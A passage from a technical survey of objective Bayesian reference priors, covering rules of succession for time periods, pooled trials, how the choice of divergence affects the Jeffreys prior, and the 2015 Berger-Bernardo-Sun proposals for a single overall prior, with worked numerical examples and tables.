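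De Cooman and colleagues found one further property in favour of Walley's model. Suppose the biologist learns that the next frog is red before she learns its species. With Walley's model, the updated interval depends only on the red frogs seen so far. The model loses this property if s changes as data accumulate. Similarly, Bernardo's reference posterior for the ratio of two parties' support does not depend on voters for other parties. De Cooman and colleagues left open whether quite different models could also have this property.

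### How many trials are there in a decade?

The number of trials is often as arbitrary as the number of categories. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, wrote for forecasters who use the rule of succession to estimate how often rare events happen. They imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years and ask for the probability that the next ten years will be quiet too. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial without a success gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Her assistant treats it as ten trials and multiplies the probabilities of ten further quiet years:

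11/12 × 12/13 × ⋯ × 20/21 = 11/21

With N periods instead of ten, the answer is (N+1)/(2N+1), which approaches 1/2 as N grows. The two seismologists disagree because a uniform prior on the chance per period means something different for each length of period. Before any data, the chief seismologist's prior gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, and the assistant's gives it 1/11. The forum post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* attributes the rule's tendency to overestimate the chance of events that have never happened to the same feature, because the rule gives such an event a 50% chance of happening in the first time step, however long that step is.

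Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials by a rate λ of events per year and use the prior 1/λ from Jaynes's argument about the two clocks. If S events occurred in T years, the probability of none in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

With no events, the posterior is improper, so the method adds one imaginary event and uses the exponent −(S+1). For the decade with no events, this gives 1/2, the limit that Laplace's rule approached.

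Their formula no longer depends on how one divides the decade, but neither do many others. Adding one imaginary event has the same effect as changing the prior from 1/λ to a constant. Any other power of λ would also work, because measuring time in months instead of years only multiplies such a prior by a constant, which cancels from the posterior. Jaynes obtained 1/λ alone because he required the two observers' priors to be identical, constant included. Norton objects to that requirement because the observers know that one clock runs, say, sixty times as fast as the other, so their states of knowledge are not exactly alike. He allows that the difference may be too slight to matter.

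For someone who counts events over a fixed period, the reference prior is 1/√λ. This makes the exponent −(S + 1/2), which works without adding an imaginary event even when S is zero. For the quiet decade it gives 2^(−1/2), or 0.707. The forecast is the same whether the seismologist records the number of earthquakes by year or by day, because only the total matters for λ.

The probability of a second quiet decade does change slightly if she records only whether each period had an earthquake. She would then apply the Jeffreys prior for a coin to the chance of an earthquake in each period. The next table gives the resulting probabilities, alongside those from Laplace's uniform prior.

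| Division of the first decade | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| One trial of ten years | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Ten trials of one year | 0.524 | 0.712 |
| Limit of ever shorter trials | 0.500 | 0.707 |

The Jeffreys prior is much less sensitive than the uniform prior to how outcomes are grouped, and in the limit it agrees with the answer from counting.

None of these rules is reliable when the record is very short. After one day without an earthquake, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 99.97% chance of an earthquake within ten years, and they warn against using it to forecast a period much longer than the one observed. The choice of rule matters less with more data. They estimate the chance that Chile would have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more from mid-2022 to the start of 2030. Using the three such earthquakes since 2010, they get 38% with the prior 1/λ and 24% with Laplace's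 rule applied to months. Using the fourteen since 1906, they get 44% with the prior 1/λ and 39.5% with Laplace's rule applied to years.

### Pooled trials

A yes-or-no record of each year is a pooled record, since it merges "one earthquake" with "two earthquakes" and every larger number. The effect of pooling is easiest to work out for a coin, or for a medical test on mixed samples. Suppose each person in a population has an infection with probability θ, and a laboratory mixes blood from two people and tests the mixture. The test is positive if at least one of the two has the infection, which happens with probability

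φ = 1 − (1−θ)² = θ(2−θ)

For the laboratory each mixture is a coin toss with chance φ, so the reference prior for φ is proportional to 1/√[φ(1−φ)]. To express it in terms of θ, one multiplies by dφ/dθ = 2(1−θ). The square root of 1−φ is 1−θ, which cancels, and the result is

π(θ) ∝ [θ(2−θ)]^(−1/2)

A laboratory that tests each person separately gets the prior [θ(1−θ)]^(−1/2). This has almost the same shape as the prior for pairs when θ is small, but near θ = 1 it rises without limit while the prior for pairs levels off. The prior probability that more than half the population has the infection is 1/2 for separate tests, 1/3 for pairs and only 0.02 for pools of ten. If half the population has it, 1023 of every 1024 pools of ten will be positive on average, so pooled testing can hardly distinguish an infection rate of 50% from one of 90%, and Bernardo's method gives little prior probability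 to a range that the experiment cannot resolve.

This dependence can affect the conclusions. If ten pairs are all positive, the prior for pairs gives θ a posterior mean of 0.83, while the prior for separate tests gives 0.89 from the same results. If all ten pairs are negative, both priors give about 0.024.

Grouping leaves the reference prior unchanged when the grouped record is a sufficient statistic, because the grouped and full records then give the same expected information under any prior. Two outcomes can be merged without losing information if the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every value of θ. For two people tested in order, "infected, then healthy" and "healthy, then infected" both have probability θ(1−θ), so the laboratory can merge them and record only the number infected. "Both infected" has probability θ². Its ratio to either of the others is θ/(1−θ), which depends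 on θ, so merging it with them discards information. Doing so amounts to running a different experiment, so the reference prior changes, as it does when a researcher decides to wait for the third recovery.

Suppose the biologist tosses a fair coin after each frog and writes the result next to the species. Her list of outcomes doubles in length, but the coin gives her no information about frogs. In 1972 the Soviet mathematician Nikolai Chentsov proved that Fisher information, up to a constant factor, gives the only way of measuring lengths between distributions on finite lists that is unaffected by such splitting in known proportions. Jeffreys's rule turns these lengths into a prior, so one form of invariance under regrouping leads to the Jeffreys prior. Chentsov's theorem does not cover the table of frogs, where the Jeffreys prior was very sensitive to splitting, because there the biologist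 split "any other species" into 999 species with unknown shares, which added 998 parameters to the model.

*On the method of likelihood-induced priors* (Ghaderi, 2019) uses the term coarse-graining differently, to mean averaging the logarithm of the likelihood over the unknown θ rather than merging outcomes. Ghaderi fixes the expected values of the functions of θ that appear in this average, then maximises entropy relative to the Jeffreys prior. For the most common families of models, the result is the conjugate prior, which keeps its form when Bayes's theorem is applied, as beta distributions do for a coin. The method leaves the weights of this prior free, so it does not settle how many imaginary observations each category should get.

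### The turtles as a problem of grouping

The reference method deliberately violates the invariance requirement in the Galápagos turtles example. All 225 turtles observed shared the feature. When the quantity of interest was R, the number of the island's N turtles with the feature, the probability that all N had it was 226/(N+1). When the question was "all or not all", the probability was about 0.996. The two analyses differ only in that the second merges the values of R from 0 to N − 1 into a single alternative.

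In a study of the rule of succession, Zabell (1989) traces the formula behind the low figure to a 1799 paper by Pierre Prevost and a colleague. The philosopher C. D. Broad derived it again in 1918. The result was a serious setback for those who hoped to justify induction by probability, and it prompted the early work of Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch on the problem.

A conservationist might group the outcomes differently, asking only whether at least 99% of the turtles have the feature. Taking that as the quantity of interest gives "yes" and "no" probability 1/2 each, and spreads each half evenly over the values of R it covers. The three analyses compare as follows for an island with 10,000 turtles.

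| Quantity of interest | Probability that all have the feature | Probability that at least 99% do |
|---|---|---|
| The number with the feature | 0.023 | 0.902 |
| Whether at least 99% have it | 0.025 | 0.999 |
| Whether all have it | 0.996 | 0.9996 |

The probability that at least 99% of the turtles have the feature is high in every row, ranging from about 0.9 to nearly 1 depending on the prior. The probability that all of them have it depends almost entirely on whether the prior treats "all" as a separate alternative. A sample of 225 can hardly distinguish 10,000 turtles with the feature from 9,990, so the relative probability of those two cases depends mostly on the prior.

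Bernardo defends the answer of 0.996 as the conclusion to draw when one is maximally uncertain about the question actually asked, and he thinks it may be close to what scientists believe. A zoologist who wants to know whether the feature defines the island's turtles has a good reason to ask whether all of them have it. A zoologist who will use the same data to estimate the share of turtles with the feature, and then to bet on whether an exception exists, has to choose one grouping and use it for both.

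## Does the answer depend on the divergence chosen? Work from 1997 to the present

Bernardo measured learning by the KL divergence, but there are many other ways to measure how far a posterior has moved from a prior. The theory uses a divergence in three places. The reference prior maximises the expected divergence of the posterior from the prior. The test for permissible priors uses a divergence to compare the posteriors with and without bounds on the parameter. Berger, Bernardo and Sun later used a divergence to choose a single compromise prior for several questions. In 1997 Bertrand Clarke and Dongchu Sun maximised the chi-squared divergence instead of KL, and for a model with only one parameter they got a prior different from Jeffreys's.

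### What many divergences share

An f-divergence between prior and posterior has the form

D = ∫ f( p(θ) / p(θ | x) ) p(θ | x) dθ

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking f = −log gives the KL divergence, and other choices give the chi-squared divergence and the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two densities.

A change of variable multiplies the prior and posterior densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, and so does every f-divergence. The invariance that Jeffreys wanted is therefore not a reason to choose KL over other f-divergences. It does rule out some familiar measures, such as the average squared difference between two densities, which Liu, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2014) point out depends on the choice of variable, in *On Divergence Measures Leading to Jeffreys and Other Reference Priors*.

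By Bayes's theorem, the ratio p(θ)/p(θ | x) equals p(x)/p(x | θ). The average divergence between prior and posterior therefore equals the average divergence between p(x), the distribution of the data under the prior, and p(x | θ), their distribution given θ. Van Biesbroeck (2023), in *Generalized Mutual Information and Their Reference Priors under Csiszar f-Divergence*, starts from this second form. He borrows it from sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's output depends on each input. Here the input is θ and the output is the data.

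### The case for the logarithm

One argument for KL is that it makes information from unrelated sources add up. Suppose two drawers each hold a two-headed and a two-tailed coin. We draw one coin at random from each drawer and toss it once, which reveals which coin it is. Under KL, each toss yields log 2 nats and the two together yield 2 log 2. Under the chi-squared divergence, each toss yields 1 but the two together yield 3. Under the squared Hellinger distance, doubled as in the power family below, each yields 1.17 but the two together yield 2.

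*On the Subadditivity of Mutual f-Information* (2026) studies a weaker property, that observations which are independent given θ never yield more information together than the sum of what they yield separately. KL has this property, but the two-drawer example shows that chi-squared doesn't. The paper gives a sufficient condition for the property, which other families of divergences meet, so the property doesn't single out KL either.

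The chain rule is closer to Bernardo's method. The sequential algorithm splits the total information into a part about the quantity of interest θ and a part about the nuisance parameter λ. KL allows this because the logarithm turns a product of two ratios into a sum:

log [p(θ, λ | x) / p(θ, λ)] = log [p(θ | x) / p(θ)] + log [p(λ | θ, x) / p(λ | θ)]

Other divergences turn the product into something that doesn't separate, although one can still carry out the steps.

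The third argument comes from the forecasting game in which the Jeffreys prior is the worst case. If the forecaster announces a distribution q for the data and θ comes from the prior p, the average KL loss is

I + D( p(x) ‖ q )

where I is Lindley's expected information. The best forecast is therefore the prior's own prediction p(x), and even this forecast costs I on average. An opponent who chooses p to make the forecaster's task as hard as possible has to maximise I, which is exactly what Bernardo does. For a single toss, the opponent uses a two-headed or a two-tailed coin with equal probability. The forecaster can do no better than announce 1/2 and lose log 2.

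This reading depends on the logarithm. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, so the prior predicts heads with probability 0.7. Under chi-squared loss, a forecaster minimises the average loss by announcing 0.67 instead. The smallest average loss is therefore no longer the average divergence from the prior's prediction, and a prior that maximises one need not maximise the other.

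Bernardo's argument from rewards for honest reporting also leads to the KL divergence. The logarithm is essentially the only smooth reward that depends just on the density reported at the true value and is highest, in expectation, for an honest report.

None of these arguments shows how much the prior would change under another divergence.

### A family of divergences indexed by β

Ghosh, Mergel and Liu (2011), in *A general divergence criterion for prior selection*, answered that question for a family of divergences with one index β:

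D_β = [ 1 − ∫ p(θ)^β p(θ | x)^(1−β) dθ ] / [β(1−β)]

As β tends to 0, this becomes the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. At β = 1/2 it is twice the squared Hellinger distance, and at β = −1 it is half the chi-squared divergence.

To average over the data, replace one factor p(θ | x) by p(x | θ)p(θ)/p(x). The average becomes

[ 1 − ∫ p(θ)^(1+β) E[ p(θ | x)^(−β) ] dθ ] / [β(1−β)]

where E averages over data for which θ is the true value. With k repetitions of a regular experiment, the posterior is nearly normal with variance 1/(k i(θ)). Its density at the true value, raised to the power −β, is

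(2π / (k i(θ)))^(β/2) exp[ ½β k i(θ) (θ − θ̂)² ]

The quantity k i(θ)(θ − θ̂)² behaves like the square of a standard normal variable, so the exponential averages 1/√(1−β), provided β is below 1. Apart from constants and powers of k, the prior then enters only through

∫ p(θ)^(1+β) i(θ)^(−β/2) dθ

Let u(θ) = √i(θ)/p(θ). Up to a factor that is the same for all θ, u(θ) measures how much the data can be expected to raise the density at θ relative to its prior value if θ is the true value. The integral is the average of u^(−β) under the prior. The average of u under the prior is the integral of √i, which is the same for every prior.

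The method minimises the average of u^(−β) when β is between 0 and 1, and maximises it when β is between −1 and 0. Both cases amount to maximising the average of a concave function of u, just as the KL case maximises the average of log u. When the mean of u is fixed, the average of a concave function is largest if u is constant. This makes p proportional to √i, which is the Jeffreys prior.

When β is below −1, u^(−β) is convex, so a constant u gives the smallest average and the Jeffreys prior is the worst choice. No best prior exists, because lowering the prior towards zero over some range of values raises the average without limit.

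Squared Hellinger and KL therefore lead to the same prior, but its advantage over other priors differs. For a coin tossed 1000 times, the leading term at β = 1/2 is 3.10 for the Jeffreys prior and 3.02 for the uniform prior. Complete knowledge of θ would give 4 under every prior, so this gap closes as tosses accumulate. Under KL the gap settles at 0.145 nats. Van Biesbroeck therefore multiplies the difference in expected information between two priors by a growing power of k before taking the limit, which is unnecessary under KL.

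The 2023 theorem extends the result to any f that behaves like a negative multiple of x^β near zero, with β between 0 and 1. Only the behaviour near zero matters, because the ratio of prior to posterior density at the true value tends to zero as data accumulate. The conditions are stricter than Bernardo's; for example, the log-likelihood must be strictly concave in θ. Liu and colleagues also obtained the Jeffreys prior for the total absolute difference between densities, which needs a separate proof because f has a kink.

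*Discussion of "Objective Priors"* (2011), a published comment on Ghosh's review, calls this agreement "reassuring". *Variational inference for approximate objective priors using neural networks* (2025) trains networks to approximate reference priors under KL or another member of the family. Since the two divergences lead to the same limit, one can use whichever is easier to compute.

### The chi-squared exception

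At β = −1 the function being averaged is u itself, so the leading term is the same for every prior, and only smaller terms can favour one prior over another. For a coin, the leading term is √(πk)/2.

Clarke and Sun studied exponential families, a class that includes coin tosses, Poisson counts and the normal distribution. According to *Selection of Divergence Priors* (Ghosh, 2020), they worked with the canonical parameter, the variable that multiplies the data in the log-likelihood. For a coin, this is the logarithm of the odds. They obtained the reciprocal of the Jeffreys prior. Ghosh and colleagues traced this result to a slip in the algebra, a factor of 1/8 that should have been 1/2. Van Biesbroeck still cited the reciprocal in 2023.

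The corrected answer for one parameter is

π(θ) ∝ exp ∫ [ (2g(θ) − i′(θ)) / (4 i(θ)) ] dθ

where g is minus the average third derivative of log p(x | θ). For the canonical parameter of an exponential family, g equals i′, and the prior becomes i^(1/4).

Ghosh and colleagues then made an error of their own by applying the fourth root directly to the chance of heads, and reported Beta(3/4, 3/4). The fourth root is correct on the log-odds scale, where i = θ(1−θ). Converting the prior to θ divides it by θ(1−θ), which gives [θ(1−θ)]^(−3/4), or Beta(1/4, 1/4). The general formula gives the same result without the log-odds. Ghosh corrected this prior in his 2011 review and proved that the rule is invariant, but did not fix the corresponding error for Poisson counts. The table gives the priors after both corrections.

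| Unknown | KL, and every β between −1 and 1 | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads θ | [θ(1−θ)]^(−1/2) | [θ(1−θ)]^(−3/4) |
| Rate λ, from clicks counted in a fixed time | λ^(−1/2) | λ^(−3/4) |
| Rate λ, from waiting times | λ^(−1) | λ^(−1/2) |
| Normal mean, known standard deviation | constant | constant |
| Normal standard deviation σ, known mean | σ^(−1) | σ^(−2) |

After ten tosses without a head, the chi-squared prior gives a posterior mean of 0.024, about half the Jeffreys value of 0.045. The *Discussion* finds no reason to prefer the chi-squared prior, and coverage supports that view. With ten waiting times, the 95% upper limit for the rate exceeds the true rate 95% of the time under the reference prior and 96.3% of the time under the chi-squared prior. If measurement errors are asymmetric and θ only shifts the data, the chi-squared rule can give a prior that grows or shrinks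 exponentially with θ, whereas the KL rule gives a flat one.

The coin example also shows that the chi-squared criterion gives no clear best prior on the full range from 0 to 1. For a Beta(a, a) prior, the average chi-squared divergence after k tosses is close to √(πk)/2 − a. After 1000 tosses it is 27.5 for the Jeffreys prior, 27.8 for Beta(1/4, 1/4) and 27.9 for Beta(0.1, 0.1), so it keeps rising as the prior puts more weight near 0 and 1. Beta(1/4, 1/4) comes from an expansion that holds only away from 0 and 1.

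Some statisticians replace the likelihood in Bayes's theorem with another scoring rule to protect the posterior against outliers. Chi-squared is again the exception in this setting. *On default priors for robust Bayesian estimation with divergences* (2020) gives one formula for the prior that covers every divergence index between −1 and 1, and *Objective Bayesian inference with proper scoring rules* (2017) derives a separate condition at −1, the chi-squared case.

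### Direction

The direction of the divergence between prior and posterior matters more than the exact value of β. At β = 1 the family becomes the KL divergence of the prior from the posterior, the reverse of Bernardo's, and the expansion no longer holds. Averaged over data, this divergence grows in proportion to k. For the mean of normal data with standard deviation σ, its leading term is k times the variance of the prior, divided by σ². Maximising that term puts half the probability at each end of the permitted range, which is clearly not a neutral prior. Adding the divergences in both directions, as Jeffreys did in 1946 to compare distributions of data, would have the same effect here.

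For estimation and testing, Bernardo uses his own symmetric measure, the intrinsic discrepancy, which is the smaller of the two directed KL divergences. For the coins with chances 0.9 and 0.5, the two divergences are 0.368 and 0.511, so the intrinsic discrepancy is 0.368. It remains finite when one distribution allows outcomes that the other rules out, as with buses that run every 10 or every 12 minutes. It is also additive, since n independent observations multiply both divergences by n. Replacing KL with it would not change the reference prior, because with many data the divergence of posterior from prior is nearly always the smaller one.

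### Models without a normal limit

Le, in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors under a General Class of Divergence*, extends the explicit formula of 2009 to the power family. For β between −1 and 1, excluding 0, the prior is the limit, up to a constant, of

f_k(θ) = { E[ π*(θ | x)^(−β) ] }^(−1/β)

where π* is any suitable starting prior and E averages over data from k repetitions at θ. The formula does not require a normal posterior. As β tends to 0 it becomes the exponential of an average logarithm, as before.

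The formula also shows why the prior often does not depend on β. If the posterior in large samples has the same shape for every true θ and differs only in width, its height at the true value is a random factor divided by the width. The average of the random factor's power is the same for every θ, so the prior is one over the width whatever β is. This holds for all regular models, where the shape is normal, and for the bus timetable, where the prior is 1/θ.

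The shape does change with θ when observations are uniformly distributed between θ and θ². The reference prior is then the proportional rate at which the interval lengthens, (2θ − 1)/[θ(θ − 1)], times a correction factor. As θ goes from just above 1 to very large values, the correction falls by a factor of 2.7 under KL and 3.3 at β = 1/2. So the choice of divergence slightly affects the reference prior even with one parameter. Under chi-squared, Le finds no general formula for such models, and some have no reference prior.

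The test of permissibility is more sensitive to the choice of divergence. If P is the formal posterior probability of the bounded range, the divergence between the restricted and formal posteriors is (1 − P^β)/[β(1−β)], which becomes −log P for KL. This has an upper limit for positive β but not for KL, which is why the flat prior fails under KL in the 2009 example of a location model with extremely heavy tails. The flat prior passes at β = 1/2 because data that give a small P become rare as the range widens, and each can add only a limited amount to the average, which shrinks towards zero. The flat prior on whole numbers in the example of Fraser, Monette and Ng fails under every divergence in the family, because P is 1/3 for about half the data however wide the range. KL is therefore the stricter test, but a prior that fails only under KL may do little harm in practice.

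### Several parameters

With several parameters and no ordering among them, the argument about concave functions still holds if the determinant of the information matrix replaces i. Liu and colleagues obtained Jeffreys's general rule for β between −1 and 1. Changing the divergence therefore does not fix that rule's failures. Even chi-squared, which gives the fourth root of the determinant for canonical parameters, leaves the prior flat on Stein's hundred means.

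They also tried an inverse Gaussian distribution, which describes how long a drifting particle takes to reach a barrier. The chi-squared prior for its mean μ and shape λ is μ^(−9/4) λ^(1/4), whereas Jeffreys's rule gives μ^(−3/2) λ^(−1/2). The distribution belongs to an exponential family, although they present it as a case outside those families, and the fourth-root rule gives the same prior.

When one parameter is of interest, Bernardo's steps still work with another divergence, but a different kind of average appears. Let s be the standard deviation with which one repetition determines θ when λ is also unknown. KL takes the geometric mean of 1/s over the conditional prior for λ. The power family gives

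π(θ) ∝ { average of s^β }^(−1/β)

Suppose that at one value of θ, s is 1 or 4 with equal probability, depending on λ, and at another it is always 2. Under KL, the two values have the same prior density because the geometric mean of 1 and 4 is 2. With β = 1/2, the first value's density is 11% lower than the second's, and with β = −1/2 it is 12.5% higher.

Changing the divergence has no effect in many standard problems. Liu and colleagues found that for normal data the prior for the variance θ₁ is 1/θ₁ under every β. For the ratio μ/σ, s does not depend on the nuisance parameter, so every kind of average gives the same result. For the area of a rectangle, s is spread almost evenly from 0 to the cut-off c whatever the area, and the prior in terms of the sides α and β is still √(α² + β²). In the examples so far, the order of the parameters has changed the prior far more than the choice of divergence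 has.

### Priors that must satisfy a constraint

Divergences disagree more when the prior has to fit some known fact. Suppose the average of a function g(θ) is known. Van Biesbroeck (2024), in *Properly constrained reference priors decay rates for efficient and robust posterior inference*, works this out for β between 0 and 1. Raising the prior slightly at θ changes the leading term in proportion to (p/√i)^β. At the maximum, this must equal a constant plus a multiple of g, so

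π(θ) = √i(θ) · [λ₀ + λ₁ g(θ)]^(1/β)

With KL divergence, log(p/√i) replaces the power, so the prior is proportional to √i(θ) · exp[λ₁ g(θ)]. In both cases, the prior is the Jeffreys prior times a correction factor.

The difference can be slight. In an example from the 2023 paper, the prior for a coin must be a beta distribution with mean 2/3. Maximising the leading term gives roughly Beta(0.91, 0.46) for β = 1/2 and Beta(0.84, 0.42) for KL.

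Van Biesbroeck worries that the exponential can make the tails of the prior much thinner than those of the Jeffreys prior, giving the constraint too much influence. For a coin with a known mean, the power form can be harsher, because its bracket can reach zero and the exponential cannot. With β = 1/2 and any prior density allowed, a required mean below 1/6 makes the bracket zero over part of the range. A mean of 0.1 gives zero prior probability to every chance of heads above about 0.65, and no run of heads could then give those values any posterior probability.

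He uses constraints mainly to repair improper posteriors. His example is a bell curve centred on μ whose left and right halves have different widths, σ₁ and σ₂. The Jeffreys prior for this model gives an improper posterior. Requiring that the average of (σ₁σ₂)^ε be finite leads to

(σ₁σ₂)^(γ−1) / (σ₁ + σ₂), with γ = ε/β

At γ = 1/2 this equals the prior from the sequential method with the two widths grouped together. In simulations with all three parameters equal to 2, the posteriors for different γ were hard to tell apart with 50 observations. Since only the ratio ε/β matters, one can usually switch to another divergence and recover the same prior by adjusting ε. The result depends mostly on the strength of the constraint.

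Constraints on two unrelated quantities give a stronger reason to prefer KL. Suppose two coins are unrelated, and we know only that each has an average chance of heads of 0.3. Under KL the correction is exp(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂), which is a product, so the coins stay independent. With β = 1/2 it is (λ₀ + λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂)², which is not a product. The probability that both coins land heads is then 0.075 instead of 0.09. If the first coin lands heads, the probability of heads for the second drops from 0.30 to 0.25, although nothing we were told connects them.

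## One prior for every question: the proposals of 2015

Reference analysis uses one prior for the mean μ of normal data and another for μ/σ, so an analyst who reports both is not drawing them from a single joint posterior. Prediction raises a similar difficulty, because the next observation depends on every unknown parameter in the model and none of them is the quantity of interest.

Berger, Bernardo and Sun took up this problem in 2015. They wanted one joint prior whose posterior for each quantity would be close to that quantity's reference posterior. They also argued that a separate computation for every quantity is a burden, that users sometimes care about a quantity for which nobody has derived a reference prior, and that non-specialists find a single prior easier to accept. *Bayesian Analysis* published their paper with four comments, all titled *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo,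 and Sun* (2015), by Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña, by Datta and Liseo, by Rousseau, and by Sivaganesan. Berger, Bernardo and Sun replied in their *Rejoinder* (2015).

### When the questions share a prior

Sometimes the reference prior is the same for every parameter in the model, as 1/σ is for the mean and standard deviation of normal data. Berger and colleagues recommend using such a prior for every question about the model, and they list other models that have one. For example, if the stress on a component and its strength follow exponential distributions with unknown means η₁ and η₂, the reference prior is 1/(η₁η₂) for either mean and for the probability that the strength exceeds the stress.

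Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña remark that this is not really a method, since the problem disappears when the priors agree. They also point to a disturbing case that Berger and colleagues had found. Two measurements on each person, such as height and weight, may follow a joint normal distribution with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ. One can describe the spread by 1/σ₁, 1/[σ₂√(1−ρ²)] and −ρσ₂/σ₁ instead of σ₁, σ₂ and ρ. The two means and these three quantities then share one reference prior, whatever their order. In the usual parameters it is

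1 / [σ₁²(1−ρ²)]

This prior works well for μ₁, σ₁ and ρ but gives poor posteriors for μ₂ and σ₂, although μ₂ is one of the five parameters for which it is the reference prior. The choice of nuisance parameters can therefore lead to a poor posterior even for the parameter of interest. Berger and colleagues conclude that the parameters must be "natural, in some sense", but the method can't determine which parameters are natural.

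Swapping the two measurements gives a second prior, with σ₂² in place of σ₁². The ordinary average of the two priors is worse than either alone. It also depends on arbitrary constants, because an improper prior can be multiplied by any constant, which changes its weight in the average. In a geometric mean the constants cancel. Datta and Liseo proved that a geometric mean also gives a proper posterior whenever all the priors in it do. Here the geometric mean is 1/[σ₁σ₂(1−ρ²)], the prior that James Berger and Dongchu Sun recommended in 2008 after studying 21 quantities in this model.

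### The nearest prior in a family

If the reference priors differ, one can choose a convenient family of joint priors and find the member whose posteriors are closest to the separate reference posteriors. Berger and colleagues apply this approach to m categories with unknown probabilities θ₁, …, θₘ.

If category i has come up x times in n observations, the reference posterior for θᵢ is Beta(x+½, n−x+½). The family consists of the Dirichlet priors that give every category the same weight a. Since weights add when one merges categories, such a prior gives θᵢ the posterior Beta(x+a, n−x+(m−1)a). The best a minimises the average divergence between the two:

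d(a) = Σ p(x) D( Beta(x+½, n−x+½) ‖ Beta(x+a, n−x+(m−1)a) )

The sum runs over x from 0 to n, and p(x) is the probability of x observations in the category when θᵢ has its reference prior, Beta(½, ½). All categories contribute equally, so one sum is enough. In other problems the analyst can give more weight to the more important quantities.

With two categories the minimum is at a = 1/2, where the two posteriors coincide. For m categories, with m from 10 to 1000, Berger and colleagues found numerically that the minimum is near 0.8/m for every sample size they tried. With 100 observations it is 0.083 for 10 categories and 0.00076 for 1000. They round 0.8/m to 1/m, which they still recommend in their later survey. The total weight helps to explain the result. The reference prior for one category counts as one imaginary observation, split equally between that category and the rest, and m weights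 of 1/m also add up to one. Weights of 1/2 add up to m/2, which is 500 imaginary observations for 1000 categories.

The paper's example has 1000 categories and three observations, two in category 240 and one in category 876. The table gives the posterior mean probabilities.

| Weight per category | Category 240 | Category 876 | The 998 empty categories together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.995 |
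| 1/2 (Jeffreys) | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.992 |
| 1/m | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The categories that contain all the data get less than 1% of the probability under the Jeffreys prior, but three quarters with weight 1/m.

After the three frogs of one species, the weight 1/m gives a probability of (3 + 1/m)/4 that the next frog is of that species too. This never drops below 3/4, whereas the weight 1/2 gave only 0.007 with 1000 species. The reference prior for that one species gives 0.875 for any m, so the compromise differs from it by at most 0.125.

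### Empty categories

The divergence is much larger for categories that have no observations. With 100 observations, p(0) is 0.056, so empty categories get little weight in the average d(a), even though at least 900 of 1000 categories must be empty. This happens because the Beta(½, ½) prior behind p(x) gives each category an average share of 1/2, which is impossible for 1000 categories at once. For an empty category alone, the divergence is 5.4 nats at a = 1/m. It reaches its minimum of 1.1 nats when a is about 0.2, some 200 times as large.

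The effect is also easy to see in a small table. Suppose there are ten equally common categories and ten observations. Any given category stays empty in 35% of samples. The 95% upper limits for the share of an empty category are then:

| Prior | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Weight 1/m for each category | 0.054 |
| Weight 1/2 for each category | 0.126 |
| Uniform, weight 1 for each category | 0.146 |
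| Reference prior for that category | 0.171 |

The true share is 0.1, so with weight 1/m the limit is too low whenever the category is empty, and its coverage is only 65%. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) calls the overall prior inadequate when there are zero counts, finds similar problems with the reference prior for a single category, and sees no need to depart from the uniform prior. That is reasonable for ten categories, but the uniform prior does worst of all in the example with 1000.

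### The mean, the standard deviation and their ratio again

Berger and colleagues also applied the distance method to normal data when the analyst is interested in μ, σ and μ/σ, considering priors of the form 1/σ^a. The average divergence is infinite on the full range of the parameters, so they restricted μ and σ to three successively wider ranges, for which the best a was 1.139, 1.077 and 1.016. They therefore recommended a = 1, the usual prior.

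With only two observations, the resulting posterior for μ/σ was close to the reference posterior in almost every sample they tried, and with more than four they could no longer see a difference on a graph. This is useful because most people would use the prior 1/σ anyway.

The example is a weaker test of the method. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña objected that the family of priors almost guaranteed the result, because a = 1 is exactly right for two of the three quantities. They suggested the larger family (2σ²+μ²)^(−a₁) σ^(−a₂), which contains the reference priors for all three. Berger and colleagues conceded that their result was probably inevitable and that the larger family might have given a different one, though the computation would have been much harder.

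### A reference prior one level up

The hierarchical method does not fix the weight a in advance. It treats a as unknown and gives it a reference prior:

1. Choose a family of proper priors π(θ | a) that suits the problem. For categories this is again the Dirichlet family with equal weights a.
2. Integrate θ out, which leaves a model p(x | a) with one unknown.
3. Find the reference prior π(a) for that model.
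4. Average the family over it: π(θ) = ∫ π(θ | a) π(a) da.

The sequential method also integrates out nuisance parameters, but here the analyst integrates out all the θ's first and then applies the reference prior to a hyperparameter that the analyst introduced.

When there are many more categories than observations, Berger and colleagues found that the reference prior for a is approximately

π(a) ∝ a^(−1/2) (a + n/m)^(−3/2)

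This gives probability 1/2 to a total weight ma below n/3. The prior depends on the sample size because all n observations share the same θ's and so are not independent once θ has been integrated out. It is proper, which is rare for a parameter without an upper limit. A very large a makes all the categories equally common, and no finite sample can rule that out, so the likelihood does not fall to zero as a grows, and a prior with infinite mass at large a would give an improper posterior. Berger and colleagues write that they were surprised to discover the prior was proper, and noticed this feature of the likelihood only afterwards.

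The data can now influence the total weight. When m is very large, the posterior for this weight depends on the sample only through its size and the number of non-empty categories. If 100 observations fall in only 5 categories, the most probable total weight is about 0.8. If they fall in 60, it is about 59, because observations spread over so many categories suggest that many others remain unseen. Datta and Liseo found in several calculations that the total weight was rarely above 2, but that can hold only when the observations fall in few categories. In the example with three observations, the hierarchical prior gives probabilities of about 0.42 to category 240, 0.21 to category 876 and 0.36 to all the empty categories together.

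The method also handles Stein's hundred means. The family gives each μᵢ a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², so each observation has variance 1 + τ², and the reference prior for τ² is proportional to 1/(1+τ²). With 100 observations whose squares sum to 200, the posterior mean of Σμᵢ² is about 101. The flat prior gives 300, and the true value is 100.

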